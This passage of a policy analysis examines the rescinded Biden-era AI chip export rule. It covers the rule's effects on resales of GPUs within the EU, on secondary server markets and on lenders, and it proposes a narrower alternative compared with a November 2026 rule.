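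The next administration's Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that companies including Nvidia had opposed it from the start, and Morrison Foerster reports that US partners and allies also protested.

The rule would have complicated resales within the European Union, where goods normally move between all 27 members without customs checks. Only 10 of those members were on the allied list. A German company could have sold 2,000 H100s to a French company after collecting a certificate. It would have needed a US license to sell the same chips to a Polish company, and the sale would have counted against Poland's allocation. Poland is a NATO ally, and the text of the regulation gives no reason to think that a server there was more likely to end up in China than one in Spain.

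The rule would also have made AI servers harder to resell in the middle tier. Data center owners often replace chips after a few years and rely on selling the old ones to recover some of their cost. An owner in Warsaw would have needed a license for every local buyer, and BIS would have refused the license once Poland had used up its allocation. Lenders that accept servers as collateral would have had the same problem when selling them after a default.

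A narrower rule could have met some of these objections without giving up control over large transfers. BIS could have extended LPP to sales within a country and treated the whole European Union as one destination for resales, while still requiring a license for thousands of chips at a time. The November 2026 rule instead exempts most middle-tier countries regardless of the size of the sale, so a dealer in Warsaw can sell 10,000 H100s to a Polish-owned company without a license.
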